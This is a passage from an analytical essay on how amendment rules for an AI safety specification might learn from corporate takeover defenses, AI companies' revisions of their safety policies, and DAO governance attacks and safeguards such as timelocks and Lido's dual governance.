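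Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The trustees therefore had a right to be consulted but could not veto changes. They also lacked a board majority until April, when Vas Narasimhan joined and gave them their fourth seat. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Trustees who objected to a new policy would have to replace directors, which is a drastic response to a disagreement about one document.

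OpenAI had made a comparable change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The revision also dropped persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks and left it to other policies. The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework, company leadership decides on them and the board's safety committee oversees the process, as with decisions about models. OpenAI made this revision before the 2025 reorganization, while the nonprofit was still fully in control.

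| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main loosening | No longer promises to pause regardless of what rivals do | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them |
| Who decides on changes | The board | Company leadership |
| Guardians' part | Consultation with the trust | Oversight by the board's safety committee |
| Reason involving competitors | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front | The risks may already have changed once a rival releases such a system |

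Protecting control of the companies evidently did not stop their safety rules from changing. Whether it should have is harder to say. If the old thresholds were impossible to measure, revising them was a correction that a good amendment process should allow. A critic can reply that a promise to pause matters only when competitors are moving ahead, so dropping it then removes most of its value. Both readings fit the same document, and each company's management and board could choose between them without involving anyone else.

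The defenses at both companies protect control of the board, but the safety policies are ordinary company documents that can be changed without the votes a charter amendment requires. A safety agreement that copied only Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation would have the same gap. To close it, the guardians would need a say in changes to the specification, at least those that weaken a safeguard.

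The companies' shared reason for loosening their rules would have less force in an agreement between rivals. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind, but if one specification binds all the leading developers, none of them falls behind another by obeying it. That reason would regain its force as soon as a serious competitor stayed outside the agreement or left it. The parties should therefore decide in advance what happens in that case and who must confirm that the competitor is a real threat before any member can cite it to weaken the rule.

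## Do defenses entrench incumbents? The evidence across devices

Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their safety rules while the same people stayed in charge. Critics of takeover defenses have long made a similar complaint, that defenses protect whoever already has power, however they use it. Studies of a single device can only partly test this, because most companies have several defenses. Economists have therefore also counted how many defenses each company has, and studied state laws that ease takeover pressure on many companies at once.

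### Two theories of protection

In the pessimistic theory, managers who need not fear a takeover put in less effort, expand the company for the sake of its size, or take more for themselves. Economists call this the managerial entrenchment hypothesis, and it predicts that defenses lower a company's value. The rival theory, the shareholders' interest hypothesis, predicts that they raise it. Karpoff and Wittry describe three ways this could happen:

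- The board can hold out for a higher price than scattered shareholders would get by themselves.
- Managers can finish projects that outsiders undervalue and that a buyer would shut down.
- Suppliers, customers and employees can rely on the company's promises, because a new owner is less likely to arrive and break them.

Both theories can be true of different companies, or even of the same one. A staggered board that lets a good manager finish a long project would also let a bad manager finish a bad one. The theories conflict only over the average effect, which decades of research have not settled. Karpoff and Wittry call this the "takeover defense puzzle".

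### Twenty-four provisions, then six

*Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2003) introduced the governance index, which hundreds of later studies have used. The index draws on 24 provisions that a research group tracked for investors at about 1,500 large American companies. Each company got one point for every provision that weakened its shareholders' rights. Some of these provisions were takeover defenses, such as staggered boards and poison pills, and others were state takeover laws, severance packages or rules protecting directors from lawsuits. The index doesn't measure how strong a provision is, so a supermajority rule earns one point whether the threshold is 51% or 100%.

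Gompers and his co-authors called companies with five points or fewer "democracies" and those with 14 or more "dictatorships". An investor who bought shares in the democracies and bet against the dictatorships by selling their shares short would have earned 8.5% a year, after adjusting for risk, from September 1990 to December 1999. Over that period, a gap of that size would leave one portfolio worth about twice as much as the other. By 1999, each extra point on the index was associated with a Tobin's Q about 0.11 lower.

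Gompers and colleagues considered three explanations for the gap in returns. Weak shareholder rights might have led to waste that investors had underestimated, or managers might have seen trouble coming and protected their jobs in advance. The provisions might also have been common at companies that did badly in the 1990s for unrelated reasons. They found some evidence of waste, since companies with high scores invested more and made more acquisitions, but none that managers had seen trouble coming. Other company traits explained up to a third of the gap.

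Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, asked which of the 24 provisions accounted for these results. Their entrenchment index counts only six: staggered boards, poison pills, golden parachutes (payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover), limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws, and supermajority rules for mergers and for charter amendments. Companies with more of the six had lower values, while the other 18 were not linked to lower value or returns. Buying companies with none of the six and selling short those with five or six would have earned about 7% a year from 1990 to 2003.

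To see whether low value came first, they used companies' scores in 1990 to predict their values from 1998 to 2002. High scores still went with low values, even after adjusting for value in 1990. But a company that was already in slow decline in 1990 could produce the same pattern. They also relied on institutional investors' votes at the end of the period to choose the six provisions. Investors might have opposed those provisions partly because they had seen companies with them do badly.

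### Why the gap in returns disappeared

In *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010) repeated the portfolio tests with later data. The table gives the risk-adjusted monthly gain from buying companies with very low scores and selling short those with very high ones.

| Index and weighting | 1990–1999 | 2000–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance index, weighted by company size | 0.69% | Indistinguishable from zero |
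| Governance index, equal weights | 0.49% | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Entrenchment index, weighted by company size | 1.23% | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Entrenchment index, equal weights | 0.60% | Indistinguishable from zero |

Their explanation is that investors learned. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, but its managers waste so much money that the shares are worth only $90. As disappointing results come in, the price falls to $90 and shareholders get poor returns. Anyone who buys at $90 then earns an ordinary return, although the company is still worth less than it could be. The gap in returns should therefore disappear while the gap in value remains. They found that high scores still went with a lower Tobin's Q after 2000.

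Other evidence fits this account. Until the end of 2001, but not afterwards, earnings announcements from companies with low scores surprised investors and analysts more favorably than those from companies with high scores. Newspaper coverage of corporate governance rose sharply at about the same time, as did the number of shareholder proposals on the subject. The indices may instead have been picking up a risk that the usual adjustments miss, but adding three such risks to the calculation could not fully account for the change.

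The learning account is plausible, but it doesn't show that defenses caused the poor performance. As the study acknowledges, investors may have learned to recognize the weak companies without learning anything about their defenses.

### Do the indices measure protection?

Klausner (2018), in *Empirical Studies of Corporate Law and Governance*, argues that the indices mostly count provisions that do nothing. Since every American board already has a "shadow pill", another defense adds something only if it makes the directors harder to replace. He judges the six provisions of the entrenchment index as follows:

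| Provision | Klausner's assessment |
|---|---|
| Staggered board | Strong protection, because a bidder has to win two elections |
| Poison pill | Having one in advance adds nothing, because the board can adopt one later |
| Supermajority for charter amendments | Shareholders cannot amend the charter without the board anyway |
| Supermajority for mergers | Comes into play only after a hostile bidder has bought a majority of the shares |
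| Limits on bylaw amendments | Matter only in special cases, such as when the staggered board is in the bylaws |
| Golden parachute | Usually too small to deter a bidder, and may make managers more willing to sell |

Adding up the points compounds the problem, because a company with weaker defenses can score higher. A company with only a staggered board in its charter scores one, although it can hold off a bidder for a year or more. A company with the other five provisions scores five, but its shareholders may be able to replace the whole board at the next annual meeting. The larger governance index also counts protecting directors against the cost of lawsuits as a mark against a company, although Klausner says this is widely considered good practice.

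If most of the provisions do nothing, something else must explain why companies with higher scores on the indices tend to have lower values. Klausner attributes much of this link to the poison pill. Martijn Cremers and Allen Ferrell found that pills accounted for much of it, and Catan's study of pills had shown that companies adopt them after their value falls. Poor performance would then lead to a higher score, rather than result from it.

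Karpoff and Wittry accept that the indices are noisy but doubt that the pill makes other defenses irrelevant. Directors who adopt pills suffer in their later careers, so a board may hesitate to use one. They also cite a study by Karpoff and two other colleagues, which accounted for the possibility that likely targets adopt more defenses. It found that as many as 11 of the 24 provisions, including two of the six in the entrenchment index, made a takeover less likely, while golden parachutes made one more likely. In its strictest tests, only four provisions reduced the chance of a takeover, including the supermajority rule for mergers, which Klausner considers irrelevant.

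Klausner's account of how a takeover works is clearer, but it can't easily explain that last result. Karpoff and Wittry themselves call the evidence on individual provisions thin and say that some of the relationships change over time. The data are also poor. In the database most researchers use, the share of companies that limit charter amendments jumps from 3% in 2006 to 86.7% in 2007, probably because the compilers changed how they counted. For 2016, the same database shows 89.5% of companies limiting bylaw amendments, but a hand-checked count found 38.8%.

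Klausner's argument does not apply well to an AI safety agreement, which would have no shadow pill unless its founders created one. Voting thresholds and terms of office could therefore matter more there than at a company.

### How protected managers behave

Studies of managers' decisions can test the entrenchment theory more directly than studies of company value. In 2007, Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied acquisitions by measuring how investors reacted when a company announced that it was buying another. They found, as Bebchuk and colleagues report, that companies with higher scores on either index made worse acquisitions by this measure. Other researchers found that investors placed a lower value on these companies' cash, presumably because they expected managers to waste some of it.

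These results fit the idea that protected managers build empires, but companies choose most of their defenses, and managers who like acquisitions may also favor defenses. Karpoff and Wittry also cite a later, conflicting study in which companies with defenses made fewer but more profitable acquisitions.

In a 2003 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tried to avoid the problem of choice by using state business combination laws, of which Delaware's Section 203 is one. Because companies often have factories outside the state where they are legally based, they could separate the effect of a law from local conditions that affected all nearby factories.

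According to Baker's summary, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that managers protected from takeovers raised wages and closed fewer old plants, and that productivity and profitability fell. Their earlier study had put the wage increase at 1% to 2%. They suggested that managers wanted a "quiet life" and used their protection to avoid difficult decisions.

### State laws as experiments

Many researchers copied this approach, and by 2018 at least 81 papers had used state takeover laws to study company behavior. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that such laws are often misread. A law's effect on a company depends on several things besides its text:

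- which other takeover laws the state already had
- which defenses the company had already adopted
- whether courts had upheld the law, or the use of poison pills
- whether the company had lobbied for the law, in which case the protection was not an outside event at all

Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan rechecked the quiet-life study and, according to Klausner, found that more than half of the companies it treated as newly protected were incorporated in states that already allowed poison pills. For those companies, the new law would have added little or nothing. Catan and Kahan called this way of using the laws "nonsensical".

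Karpoff and Wittry agreed that many published results change once researchers account for the legal setting. But they found that business combination and poison pill laws affected several outcomes, and they rejected the view that every such finding must be a fluke.

Baker reexamined Karpoff and Wittry's data and found that the laws had little consistent effect. States passed their laws in different years, so the standard calculation partly compares companies in later-adopting states with companies in early-adopting ones. This distorts the results if the early laws are still having an effect. Even before he corrected for this, the gaps between protected and unprotected companies often opened at times that did not match the timing of the laws. He reaches the same overall conclusion in a revised version, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* (2025).

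Two further statistical problems make false positives more likely. More than half of American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, which makes the usual tests find an effect too often. And if 81 papers each ran one test of laws that did nothing, about four would still find a "significant" effect by chance. Most papers run many more tests than that.

Baker's results weaken the quiet-life findings but don't refute the entrenchment theory. If the laws added hardly any protection, studies of them cannot show how protection affects managers.

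Laws that strengthen the poison pill are a better test, because pills clearly stop bids. Cremers, Litov and colleagues (2019) focus on pill laws that states passed after 1990 in *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value*, a working-paper version of the study discussed earlier. Tobin's Q rose 4% to 5% at companies these laws covered, compared with similar companies elsewhere. The two groups had followed similar paths before the laws passed, and the difference grew for about five years afterward. Pill laws from 1986 to 1990 had no such effect, which the researchers attribute to legal uncertainty about pills at the time. Baker's main tests concern business combination laws between 1976 and 1995, so they do not settle whether the result for later pill laws is sound.

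### Defenses as a promise to business partners

Suppose a supplier is deciding whether to spend $10 million on equipment that only one customer needs. It will earn back $14 million if the relationship lasts, but only $3 million if a new owner takes over the customer and cuts its orders. With a 40% chance of such a takeover, the supplier can expect $9.6 million and will not invest. If takeover defenses reduce the chance to 10%, it can expect $12.9 million and will invest. The customer also gains, because it gets a supplier it could not otherwise have had.

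William Johnson, Jonathan Karpoff and Sangho Yi called this the bonding hypothesis and tested it in 2015 on companies that were going public. Karpoff and Wittry report that defenses were more common at companies with large customers and strategic partners, which have the most to gain from making credible promises. Defenses were also associated with higher company value in this group. Later studies found similar benefits at mature companies with important customers, and one found that companies use defenses to reassure key employees.

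In several studies, companies with more defenses also paid less to borrow, perhaps because lenders saw less risk that a buyer would load the company with new debt. The evidence that defenses help boards negotiate a higher price is weaker. In the study of later pill laws, companies with a pill received fewer bids and higher premiums after a law passed, but the results were only marginally significant.

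Most of the bonding evidence comes from companies that chose their own defenses, so well-run companies may simply be better at finding both good partners and good lawyers. A more important limitation for anyone protecting a mission is that a takeover defense only makes a new owner less likely to break the company's promises. It does nothing to stop the current managers from breaking them, and Anthropic's promise to pause needed protection from the company's own board.

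### Benefits that turn into costs

Johnson, Karpoff and Yi proposed in 2022 that defenses help companies when they are young and harm them later. Young companies depend heavily on a few customers and partners, and their managers usually own many shares, so managers who waste money lose some of their own. As a company ages, it depends less on these relationships, so it benefits less from protection. Its managers also own less of it, so protection does more harm because they lose less of their own money when they waste the company's.

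However, companies rarely remove their defenses. The researchers followed companies that went public between 1997 and 2011 for up to 15 years. The average company began with 2.4 of the six provisions in the entrenchment index. In a given year, 94% of companies changed nothing, 4.7% added defenses and 1.3% removed any. If every company had the same 1.3% chance each year, fewer than one in five would remove a defense in 15 years. Removal was more likely when a hedge fund owned shares or when the Harvard project against staggered boards had targeted the company. This suggests that shareholders usually need someone to organize them.

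In this sample, defenses raised value at first but began to lower it four or five years after a company went public. That could explain much of the takeover defense puzzle, since the entrenchment index comes from data on large, established companies, while the bonding studies mostly use new ones. It also agrees with the studies of staggered boards and dual-class shares, although the timing differs between devices. Karpoff and Wittry favor this explanation in their survey, but Karpoff helped develop it, and some of the apparent effect of age may come from other changes. Companies still listed after ten years are also unusual, because many of the others have been sold or have failed.

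### Removal, value and mission

The findings on company value are too mixed to support a general claim that defenses are good or bad, but there is better evidence that they make incumbents harder to remove. Klausner cites a finding that companies with staggered boards were worse at dismissing chief executives who performed badly. Vicente Cuñat and colleagues found that when shareholders voted to remove a defense, a takeover became more likely and buyers paid a higher premium. But defenses rarely make removal impossible. For example, Twitter's board adopted a poison pill against Elon Musk in April 2022 and agreed to sell to him ten days later.

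Making the people in office harder to remove would help an AI safety agreement if they were defending the rule, and harm it if they had stopped caring about the rule or had been captured themselves. We cannot distinguish these cases using studies of share value. If the quiet-life results are right, protected managers paid their workers more at shareholders' expense. A company whose mission was to provide good jobs could count that as a success.

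The quiet-life results also suggest that members of an amending body who were safe in their posts might avoid hard decisions and leave a faulty specification in force, a less dramatic risk than looting. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found that defenses were associated with poor performance in industries with little competition, where customers can't easily punish a badly run company by going elsewhere. An amending body would have no competitors, so some other pressure would have to keep it working.

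Founders can also expect the protection they choose to last, since companies rarely remove theirs. To check whether the protection is working, the parties could record how long the body takes to correct known faults and how often it weakens a safeguard without new evidence. Researchers who study corporate defenses have no comparable record for company missions, which is partly why they have relied so heavily on share prices.

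## Takeover defenses written in code

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that manages money or an online service through programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. Its members own tokens that carry votes, much as shares do, and anyone can usually buy them. When the members vote to change a rule, software applies the change. DAOs usually lack the directors who decide whether a company uses a takeover defense and the courts that can overrule those directors. The parties to an AI safety specification could use a similar system, and attackers have spent years testing the ones in DAOs.

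A DAO proposal typically includes an explanation and the code that would carry it out. Anyone with enough tokens can submit one. Members vote for a few days, and the software checks whether the proposal has a majority and whether enough tokens took part or voted in favor. A successful proposal then usually waits in a timelock, a delay that the software enforces. After the delay, anyone can run the code, as Lido's *Dual Governance* page explains for one large DAO.

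Usually fewer than 10% of DAO token holders vote, according to *The DAO hostile takeovers are coming* (Alliegro, 2022). Some DAOs let members delegate their votes to paid representatives, but payment can't guarantee honest votes. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) shows that if representatives care only about money and already lean toward one answer, no payment rule can make an honest vote strictly the most profitable choice in every case.

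### Three takeovers

Build Finance was a small DAO that invested in crypto projects. On February 9, 2022, a moderator noticed a proposal that would have let its author create new tokens at will, and urged members to vote against it. The proposal failed, but its author moved their tokens to another wallet and tried again within days. According to *Who Controls a DAO?*, the bot that announced new proposals had stopped working, and voting lasted only 24 hours. Holders of about 5,000 of the 130,000 tokens voted in favor, and nobody voted against. The attacker gained control of the treasury and took about $470,000, according to The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022).

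The attacker would have needed 13 times as many votes under Delaware's rule for charter amendments, which counts all outstanding shares. A company would also have given its shareholders notice of the meeting.

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, lost about $182 million on April 17, 2022. An attacker borrowed about $1 billion in crypto, used it to obtain more than two thirds of the votes, passed a proposal that emptied the treasury, and repaid the loan, all within a single transaction. The attacker kept roughly $80 million. Beanstalk required a two-thirds majority, but a high threshold is little protection against someone who can borrow the votes. The proposal had been public for about a day, but it took effect as soon as it passed, so nobody could react to the result. Companies prevent such last-minute vote borrowing with a record date. In Delaware, only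 people who owned shares on a set day, at least ten days before the meeting, can vote.

The third takeover was slower and harder to judge. In July 2024, an investor known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound, a crypto lending service, to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group ran. The group had bought votes on the open market, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). The proposal passed on July 28 with 51.84% of the votes cast, as Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*.

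Critics called this an attack, and some estimated that the tokens would give Humpy enough votes to influence later decisions. But the proposal, Compound's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), included limits the group had added after earlier objections. The group could invest or withdraw the tokens only when Compound's voters allowed it.

The two sides settled within a day. Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal, and Compound's head of business development proposed a new product that would pay 30% of the service's current and future reserves to holders who locked up their COMP, according to Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*. This resembles "greenmail", the payments that American companies made in the 1980s to get raiders to sell their stakes and leave. Compound's offer was open to every holder, but a large holder like Humpy could expect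 a large share of the payout. A poison pill would have made buying so many votes ruinously expensive.

### Delays and objection periods

A timelock would have given Beanstalk's members a chance to respond. Faridi (2026) reports in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* that in August 2026 the crypto exchange Binance said its monitoring had caught a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million, less than 48 hours before it could take effect. The warning would have come too late if the proposal could have taken effect immediately.

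But members also need a way to act during the delay. Compound's members knew what Humpy's proposal would do. Their delegates drafted countermeasures, including a new timelock, but Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* points out that these would not have stopped Humpy's proposal, which had already passed.

Lido, a large DAO, reserves the end of each vote for objections. Members can vote either way for three days. For two more days, they can only vote against or switch from yes to no. An attacker can't win by casting a large block of votes at the last minute, because opponents always have two days to respond. Lido's proposal to lengthen both phases to their present duration acknowledged the main disadvantage, a slower response to emergencies.

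### A council that can only cancel

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, gave a second body a veto. Its treasury was growing while members were delegating a smaller share of its tokens, so an attacker might be able to buy control for less than the treasury was worth. ENS DAO estimated that in December 2023 an attack could have returned up to three times its cost.

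In July 2024, ENS DAO's members gave an eight-person Security Council the power to cancel proposals during the timelock with four signatures. The council cannot propose or amend anything, and *Renewal of the Security Council* adds that no four members may share a legal jurisdiction, so that no single country can force the council to act. Suppose again that an attacker has an independent 20% chance of winning over each member. The attacker then has a 1% chance of winning over the five members needed to stop the council from canceling a hostile proposal, and a 5.6% chance of winning over the four needed to make it cancel every proposal.

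The veto also had a sunset provision that let anyone permanently switch it off after two years, and the old contract contained no way to extend the veto. In mid-2026 members endorsed a renewal in a preliminary vote but rejected it in the binding one by 3.86 million votes to 1.14 million. According to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council*, ENS co-founder Nick Johnson had blocked the renewal and then proposed a newly elected council. By July 20, four days before the old council's power was due to expire, the DAO had approved the new one.

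The deadline made members reconsider who should have the veto, as a sunset clause is meant to do. But an attacker with enough votes could have blocked the renewal, waited four days and then faced no veto. A guardian's power is safer if it continues until members choose a replacement.

### Leaving with a share of the treasury

Other DAOs protect a minority by letting it leave. Nouns auctions one digital picture a day and puts the proceeds into a shared treasury, and each picture carries one vote. In 2023 it adopted a rule that if owners of 20% of the pictures committed to leave, they would form a new DAO with a proportional share of the treasury and could then withdraw their money from it. This protects them from a majority that votes to spend the treasury on itself.

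In September 2023, owners of 472 pictures, about 56% of the total, left Nouns with ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) worth about $27 million, or about 35.5 ether per picture. The pictures had been selling for less than that, so traders bought them in order to leave. Someone who paid 30 ether would have made an 18% profit without needing to care how Nouns was run. Investors sometimes do the same with stock market funds that trade below the value of their holdings.

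Delaware's closest equivalent to the Nouns exit rule only lets shareholders who object to certain mergers ask a court to set a fair price for their shares. Nouns members needed no merger, court case or grievance to leave, so more than half ended up taking payouts under a rule meant to protect an outvoted minority.

An exit right also suits a treasury much better than it suits a safety rule. Members who leave Nouns take only their own share, but a developer that leaves an AI safety agreement is no longer bound by the specification, and everyone else bears the resulting danger.

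### Lido's dual governance

Lido has the most elaborate defense of this kind. It "stakes" ether for its users, which means locking it up as security for the Ethereum network in return for rewards, and gives them a token called stETH that they can later exchange for their ether. Lido handles about 24% of all staked ether. Stakers have no vote on its rules, but owners of a different token, LDO, can change the software that holds the stakers' ether. Withdrawals can take weeks or months when many people want to leave, so a hostile majority of LDO holders could change the rules before stakers got out.

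An attacker could gain much more than the votes would cost. In 2022 Alliegro estimated that about $46 million worth of LDO might pass a harmful proposal if few others voted, though he considered the scenario highly implausible. Lido held about $33 billion when Runtime Verification, a software auditing company, reviewed its new defense.

Since July 2025, stakers have been able to delay LDO holders' decisions by locking their stETH in a separate account. Lido calls this dual governance. Without opposition, a proposal that has passed the five-day vote waits three days, and then one more before anyone can run it. If stakers lock more than 1% of all stETH, the software blocks execution. The delay then depends on how much they lock. For a fraction R between 1% and 10%, the formula in *Dual Governance mechanism design* by sam, pshe and colleagues (2024) gives:

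delay in days = 5 + 40 × (R − 1%) / 9%

| Share of stETH locked | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days |
| 2% | 9 days |
| 4% | 18 days |
| 7% | 32 days |
| 10% | 45 days |

The low first threshold lets a few attentive stakers delay a proposal while the rest find out about it. LDO holders can use the same time to cancel the proposal, in which case the stakers unlock their tokens and nobody has to leave. Opposition that stays below 10% cannot block a change forever, because the delay eventually runs out. Others then have three more days to join the protest before the software opens a window of at least five hours for running pending proposals.

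If more than 10% of stETH is still locked after 45 days, a "rage quit" begins. The software converts all the locked stETH into ether, and no proposal can take effect until the withdrawals are complete and a further seven days have passed. According to Lido's *Dual Governance* note on parameter values, the people leaving must then wait another 60 days for their money. The wait grows by 15 days with each rage quit, up to 180 days, to discourage anyone from using repeated exits to paralyze Lido. Afterward the disputed proposal can go ahead without them, so even a large minority can leave safely but cannot veto it.

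Runtime Verification proved an upper limit on the delay before a rage quit. It could not prove a limit on the length of the rage quit itself, because that depends on how quickly people claim their withdrawals.

Two research groups tested the thresholds before the launch. CollectifDAO simulated stakers' behavior and found that the first threshold worked reliably between 0.75% and 1.5%, and the second between 7.5% and 12.5%. 20squares used game theory and concluded that the mechanism mostly works against plainly malicious proposals, but was less sure about proposals whose effects are unclear. It also warned that many stakers might try to lock tokens at once in a crisis, which would make locking slow and expensive. Both groups had to assume how fast stakers would react, and there is still little experience to check those assumptions against. Lido's *GOOSE-2025 & EGGs-2025 Final Report* covers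 the launch but doesn't mention stakers using the mechanism, and there is no sign that they have triggered it since.

LDO holders adopted this limit on their own power by 53.6 million votes to about 20,000. But the votes in favor were only 5.35% of all LDO, just above the required 5%, according to Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*. Under Delaware's rule for charter amendments, Lido's best defense would have failed for lack of turnout.

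### Automatic and discretionary defenses

Lido's stakers can delay governance decisions without a board acting for them, because the delay begins automatically once they lock enough tokens, even if LDO holders object. Corporate directors may use a poison pill to save their own jobs, but they can also waive the penalty for an investor who crossed the trigger by accident. Lido's software responds only to the amount of stETH locked, so a mistaken panic, a fraud and a justified protest all produce the same delay.

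The Compound case shows how difficult it can be to make the judgment that code leaves out. Humpy's group followed the procedure and won a majority of the votes cast. A Delaware court could have asked whether the investment was fair to the other owners, much as one asked whether Conrad Black's bylaws at Hollinger were made in good faith. But no court was going to rule on the proposal before the code could run, so Compound's members had to bargain.

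DAOs often restore discretion through committees. Lido has an outside committee that can push a blocked proposal through after a long deadlock, because a rage quit could otherwise stop Lido from repairing a fault in its withdrawal system. It also has an emergency committee of three Lido contributors and four members from security groups. Any five of them can switch dual governance off and return full control to LDO holders. An attacker who had already won the LDO vote could therefore defeat the stakers' defense by winning over five committee members.

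The emergency committee's power was due to end in June 2026. Lido's *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed that LDO holders extend it until June 2027. Four outside security reviews had found no critical flaw in dual governance, but AI tools were helping researchers find weaknesses in widely used code, including Lido's. The parties to an AI safety agreement would also have to decide whether to extend emergency powers, because its software might also contain an undiscovered fault.

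When a DAO has no such committee, the people who run the underlying computers sometimes step in. In 2026, an attacker spent $20,200 on votes in Neutron, a blockchain that was shutting down, and took control of two applications holding $9.5 million, as White recounts in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. The operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected network, halted their network for about 24 hours and moved much of the attacker's money to an account controlled by several companies. The attacker still escaped with $1.8 million. The operators probably did the right thing, but they stopped a whole network and answered to no legal standard like the one Delaware's courts apply to boards.

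### What DAOs could borrow from companies

Kevin Schwartz and David Adlerstein are lawyers at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, the firm of the poison pill's inventor. In *Decentralized Governance and the Lessons of Corporate Governance*, they propose that DAOs hold ordinary votes only at regular intervals, after adequate notice, and require anyone making a proposal to hold a reasonable stake. Build Finance's members might have noticed the second takeover attempt if they had known when to look. The lawyers also point out that DAO members and developers owe each other no fiduciary duties and often don't have to disclose agreements about how they will vote.

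*Who Controls a DAO?* recommends copying the corporate rule that counts absent votes as votes against a change. Turnout at most DAOs is so low that this rule would block nearly every change, much as shares whose owners gave no voting instructions have kept companies from amending their charters.

The poison pill is the hardest defense to copy in code. Alliegro suggests limiting each wallet to a fixed percentage of the tokens, such as 5%, but one person can open any number of wallets, and Build Finance's attacker had already switched to a second wallet. A corporate pill works because securities law makes large investors reveal who they are. The parties to an AI safety agreement would be known governments and developers, so a limit on each party's votes would be easier to enforce than in a DAO.

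## Designing an amendment rule for an AI safety specification

An amendment rule for an AI safety specification must let the parties correct mistakes without letting anyone loosen the specification for their own ends. Corporate anti-takeover defenses do this unevenly. Companies can tolerate that because other forces limit the damage when a defense protects the wrong people, but those forces would be weaker or absent for a safety agreement.

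### What companies have and a safety agreement lacks

If managers use a staggered board to protect a bad strategy, the share price will probably fall, publicly. An AI safety specification has no share price, and its failures may be too rare to learn from. If a rule leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90%. If the annual risk is 3%, the chance is still about 74%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the parties had chosen the safer rule.

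Shareholders who dislike a company's defenses can sell their shares, and they can lose only what they invested. Most people who would suffer from a bad AI specification would have no vote on it and no way to opt out. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) criticizes the document in which Anthropic alone sets out how Claude should behave, and calls the lack of any democratic body with authority over AI's principles a "political community deficit". An agreement among a dozen developers and governments would reduce that problem but not remove it.

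Delaware's courts can review whether directors defended a company in good faith. Rival governments may not accept any court's authority, and software applies a rule before anyone can appeal. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) sketches a partial substitute. In its hypothetical building, a verifier checks every command before it reaches the cooling equipment. An AI agent proposes letting the rooms get warmer temporarily in return for payment. The verifier predicts a temperature of 27.5°C, adds a 1°C margin for error, and rejects the plan because the total exceeds a protected ceiling of 28°C. It also reports which clause it applied, and the agent can revise the plan or appeal to an independent auditor and a human adjudicator.

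Shareholders mostly agree that they want the company to be worth more, but the parties to a safety agreement may disagree about what counts as harm, which makes it hard to prove that an amending body has failed. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, suggest marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the losing version and record who supported it. If one group kept losing across revisions, outsiders would have reason to suspect capture.

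A blocked correction may also do more harm than it would in a company, because AI changes quickly. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for a conference every three years, but its commentary says that this interval may prove too long. Together, these differences suggest that a specification should be easier to amend than a company's charter and should receive closer outside scrutiny. This is an inference, since nobody has put such an agreement into practice.

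### Binding one's successors

Legal scholars have argued for decades about when people in power may bind their successors. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes entrenchment, in its most general sense, as making political change harder than it otherwise would or should be. American law accepts a constitution that only supermajorities can amend, yet it forbids a legislature to pass a statute that its successors cannot repeal. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who give as one reason that such a statute works like a constitutional amendment but skips the amendment procedure. Other scholars see no deep justification for the ban and would let legislatures bind their successors within constitutional limits.

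Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) argue in *Symmetric Entrenchment* that a supermajority rule for repeal is generally desirable only if the measure itself had to pass by a supermajority. They expect that requirement to produce better measures, which makes up for the danger of locking them in. By this standard, founders who all sign a specification may protect it from repeal by a bare majority, but five members out of nine should not be able to adopt a rule that takes six to repeal.

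Some constitution makers value permanence less than theorists do. Versteeg and Zackin use data from democratic national constitutions and American state constitutions to challenge the common view that entrenching broad principles is a central purpose of constitutions.

A high voting threshold also makes the amendments that pass smaller. Suppose a specification allows 10 units of risk, and the nine members of the amending body would ideally allow 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, so all of them want a stricter limit. Each member votes for an amendment only if the proposed limit is closer to their ideal than the current one. If an amendment needs five votes, a proposal to cut the limit to 1 will pass. If it needs seven, no limit of 4 or less can pass, and if it needs all nine, no limit of 8 or less can.

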